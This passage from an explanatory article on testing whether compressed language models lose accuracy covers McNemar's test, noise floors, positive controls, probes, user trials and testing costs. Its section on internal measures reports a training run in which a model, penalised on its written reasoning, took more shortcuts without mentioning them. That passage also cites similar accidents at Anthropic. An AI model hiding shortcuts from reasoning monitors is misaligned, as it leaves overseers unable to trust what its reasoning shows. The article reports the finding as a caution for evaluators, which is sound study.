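| McNemar's statistic | 0.3 | 19.2 |

With only the relevant page, the test detects no loss, but there could still be one, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.3 percentage points to a loss of 2.3. With the long contracts, the loss is clear, at 4.4 standard errors. It would have been 2.6 standard errors if the firm had treated the two scores as separate tests.

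To show that load made the difference, the firm has to compare the two losses directly, not just find that one is significant and the other isn't. The 4-bit version lost a net 50 answers with long contracts and 5 with single pages. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the difference of 45 has a standard error of about 15. It is therefore about three standard errors from zero and unlikely to be due to chance.

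Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of the test, which calculates how likely a result would be if each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse. Under that assumption, 45 or more of the 85 changed answers in the first condition would get worse about a third of the time. In the second condition, 90 or more of the 130 would get worse less than once in 100,000 tries. The exact version is more reliable when few answers change, as on a saturated benchmark. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares methods of detecting AI-written text, uses it whenever fewer than 25 items changed.

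Both versions of the test assume that questions are independent. If the firm put ten questions in each prompt, one mistake early in the model's reasoning could spoil all ten answers, and the test would greatly overstate the evidence. The firm would then have to compare whole prompts instead of single answers.

McNemar's test also measures only the net change. Blagojevich and Sunderland asked two versions of one model 31,275 questions and found that the 4-bit version got only six fewer right, although 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. If most of the losses were in one kind of question, the overall result would not show this. The firm should therefore decide in advance which kinds of clause matter most and test those separately.

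### The noise floor

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question even when it always picks the most likely token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions can depend on the type and number of chips and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the computer processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

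The noise floor is the number of answers that change for such reasons. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured it with 2,400 questions and two models that choose among fixed options.

| Change | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Restarting the server with the same settings | 0 to 22 |
| Using a different engine | 6 to 16 |
| Raising the batch size from 1 to 8 | 8 to 15 |
| Calculating certain layers by another method | 10 to 14 |
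| Compressing to 8 bits | 21 to 51 |
| Compressing to 4 bits | 84 to 139 |

The effects of 4-bit compression were well above the noise, but the smallest 8-bit effect was 21 changed answers, almost the same as the 20 that changed when the researchers restarted a 4-bit version of the same model. One repeat is not enough to measure the noise, because restarting another 4-bit version changed between 4 and 22 answers, depending on which two of three runs the researchers compared. The firm should therefore run both the original and the compressed version several times.

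Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3 to 2.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers flipped when they reran it or changed the engine, the type of chip or the number of chips. At that rate, the answers to 13 to 28 of the firm's 1,000 questions would flip. Such flips should go in both directions about equally often, so they rarely create a false loss in McNemar's test, but they make a real loss harder to detect.

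Another reason not to judge a version by its number of flips is that versions with similar numbers can score differently. Kübler and colleagues tested one 8-bit version of the model that flipped 8.7% of answers and scored slightly higher than the original. Another, which used 8-bit numbers only in its attention calculations, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. McNemar's test flagged only the second. Both would have failed a rule that rejected any version with at least 5% flips, and passed one that ignored drops of up to 2 points.

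The firm also has to measure the floor at each load level, because small differences have more time to grow in longer answers. Yuan and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 12 combinations of chip type, chip number and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 points on the 30 AIME24 problems, or nearly three problems, compared with about 1 point on MATH-500. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed the variation on AIME24 and most of it on MATH-500. They recommend either using 32-bit arithmetic or averaging several runs with random sampling. But a 32-bit test might miss a fault in the 16-bit arithmetic that users get, so repeated runs of the deployed system are safer here.

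### The positive control

A test that finds no loss may be too weak. Testers can check this with a positive control, a deliberately damaged copy of the model that the test must detect. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a similar control for the middle-ear reflex. They showed that the reflex weakened in chinchillas after noise known to destroy synapses. Researchers can't deliberately destroy a volunteer's synapses, which is one reason normal results in people are hard to interpret.

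The damage should be similar to the suspected change, and it should be mild, because almost any test would catch a model with half its layers missing. Testers could produce a graded series by rounding a model's weights to fewer bits. When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights to 6 bits, 1.3% of its choices on familiar questions changed, and when they rounded them to 4 bits, 4.3% changed. The law firm could make a 3-bit copy of its own model. But altering a model's weights doesn't always make it worse, so the firm would first have to confirm, with a separate set of long contracts, that the 3-bit copy missed more clauses.

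If the test then detects degradation in the 3-bit copy but not in the 4-bit version, the firm can conclude that any similar loss in the 4-bit version is probably smaller. If it detects none in either, the firm can't conclude anything about the 4-bit version and needs more questions or a heavier load.

The firm could also change a known share of the correct answers in its results to wrong ones and see whether its statistical analysis detects the drop. That would test whether it has enough questions, but not whether long contracts are the right kind of load.

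### Internal measures that stay out of training

Output probabilities can change before answers do. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six of Laya's layers, only 0.9% of its choices on familiar questions changed. But its calibration error, the average gap between how confident it was and how often it was right, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Rescaling the model's confidence with a single number brought the error down to 3.6%, so the deletion had mostly distorted its confidence and left its ability to choose intact. A change like this is a reason to test further, but it is not by itself evidence of a loss.

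The firm could also train a probe to detect from the activations whether a contract contains a particular clause. If the probe became less accurate on the 4-bit version while the answers stayed correct, the firm could try longer contracts. It should not train the model to improve the probe's reading, because training reinforces any change that does so, including changes that affect the reading but not the processing the probe is meant to measure.

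This can happen with written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's reasoning during one training run. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who searched the reasoning for shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking.

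In fact, shortcuts seem to have become more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports a 26% increase in features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The penalised run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

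Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several similar accidents at Anthropic (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). These cases involved text, not probes, but it is reasonable to infer that probes would be affected in the same way, and keeping some probes out of training takes little effort. Developers should also avoid choosing between versions of a model based on a probe's reading, since repeated selection can have the same effect as training.

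### Trials with real users

The firm's test covers only the problems the firm thought of, so the firm should also watch what happens when lawyers use the new version. It could give the 4-bit version to a random half of the lawyers for a month, without telling anyone who has which version, and count how often each group corrects an answer. Both groups would work over the same period, so a run of difficult contracts should affect them about equally.

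Anthropic adopted a similar precaution after the faults of spring 2026. Changes that might reduce quality now go through a trial period and a wider set of evaluations before the company releases them gradually. It also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. That spring, the combined effects of overlapping changes had looked like one broad but inconsistent decline. A gradual release makes it easier to trace a decline to a particular change, provided the company doesn't introduce several at once.

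### Costs and false alarms

Small losses require a lot of questions. If a share p of answers changes and the true loss is δ, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly:

N = p · (2.49 / δ)²

This follows from Kübler and colleagues' formula for the test's sensitivity, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The figures in the table apply if 8.5% of answers change, as they did in the firm's test with single pages.

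| True loss | Questions needed |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 210 |
| 2 points | 1,300 |
| 1 point | 5,300 |
| 0.3 points | 58,000 |

Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 points with about 20,000 questions, but only 4.2% of answers had changed, and the result was only just significant.

Long contexts add to the cost. Running the original, the 4-bit version and the damaged copy three times each at all four contract lengths would require 36,000 answers. At 500 tokens a page, the models would have to process more than a billion tokens, three quarters of them in the 200-page contracts. The firm could start with the longest contracts and test the other lengths only if it finds a loss there.

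The firm could also drop questions whose answers never change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing those questions shortened the test by almost half but kept 86 to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. The firm should use the long contracts to choose which questions to drop, because compression might make a question harder in a long document even if it is always easy on a single page.

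Testing many conditions leads to false alarms. With 20 independent tests and no real loss, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which here sets a limit of 0.25% for each. The firm's hypothetical result with long contracts would easily meet that limit. The evidence is less clear for one of the 8-bit models that Kübler and colleagues tested, which lost only 0.11 points. The test that pooled all the benchmarks found nothing significant, but two others gave p-values just over 1%. The researchers applied three tests to each of 13 altered models, so this could easily be chance. Repeating the test with new questions would help settle it, though the firm might reasonably decide that such a small loss doesn't matter either way.

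### Testing without access to the weights

Users of a commercial API can follow most of these steps if the old version of the model is still available. If it may be withdrawn, they should save its answers beforehand, much as an employer records a baseline audiogram before a worker has spent long in a noisy factory. They should ask each question several times on different days to measure how much the answers normally vary, because they cannot control the provider's chips or batch sizes.

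Outsiders can't damage a copy of the model to use as a positive control, but they can use a setting known to make it perform worse. GPT-6.2 Astra was less consistent at low reasoning effort than at the highest, so a test for small losses in that model should be able to distinguish the two settings. A smaller model from the same company could also serve as a control, but the difference might be too large to show whether the test can detect a mild loss.

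Outsiders can't use probes, but some services report output probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Users could use this method to decide when to repeat a more expensive stress test. If that test shows a loss, they will know that the service has got worse at their task, but usually not whether the cause was the weights, the engine or a new system prompt. They can still send the provider the exact questions whose answers got worse, so its engineers can try to reproduce the problem.
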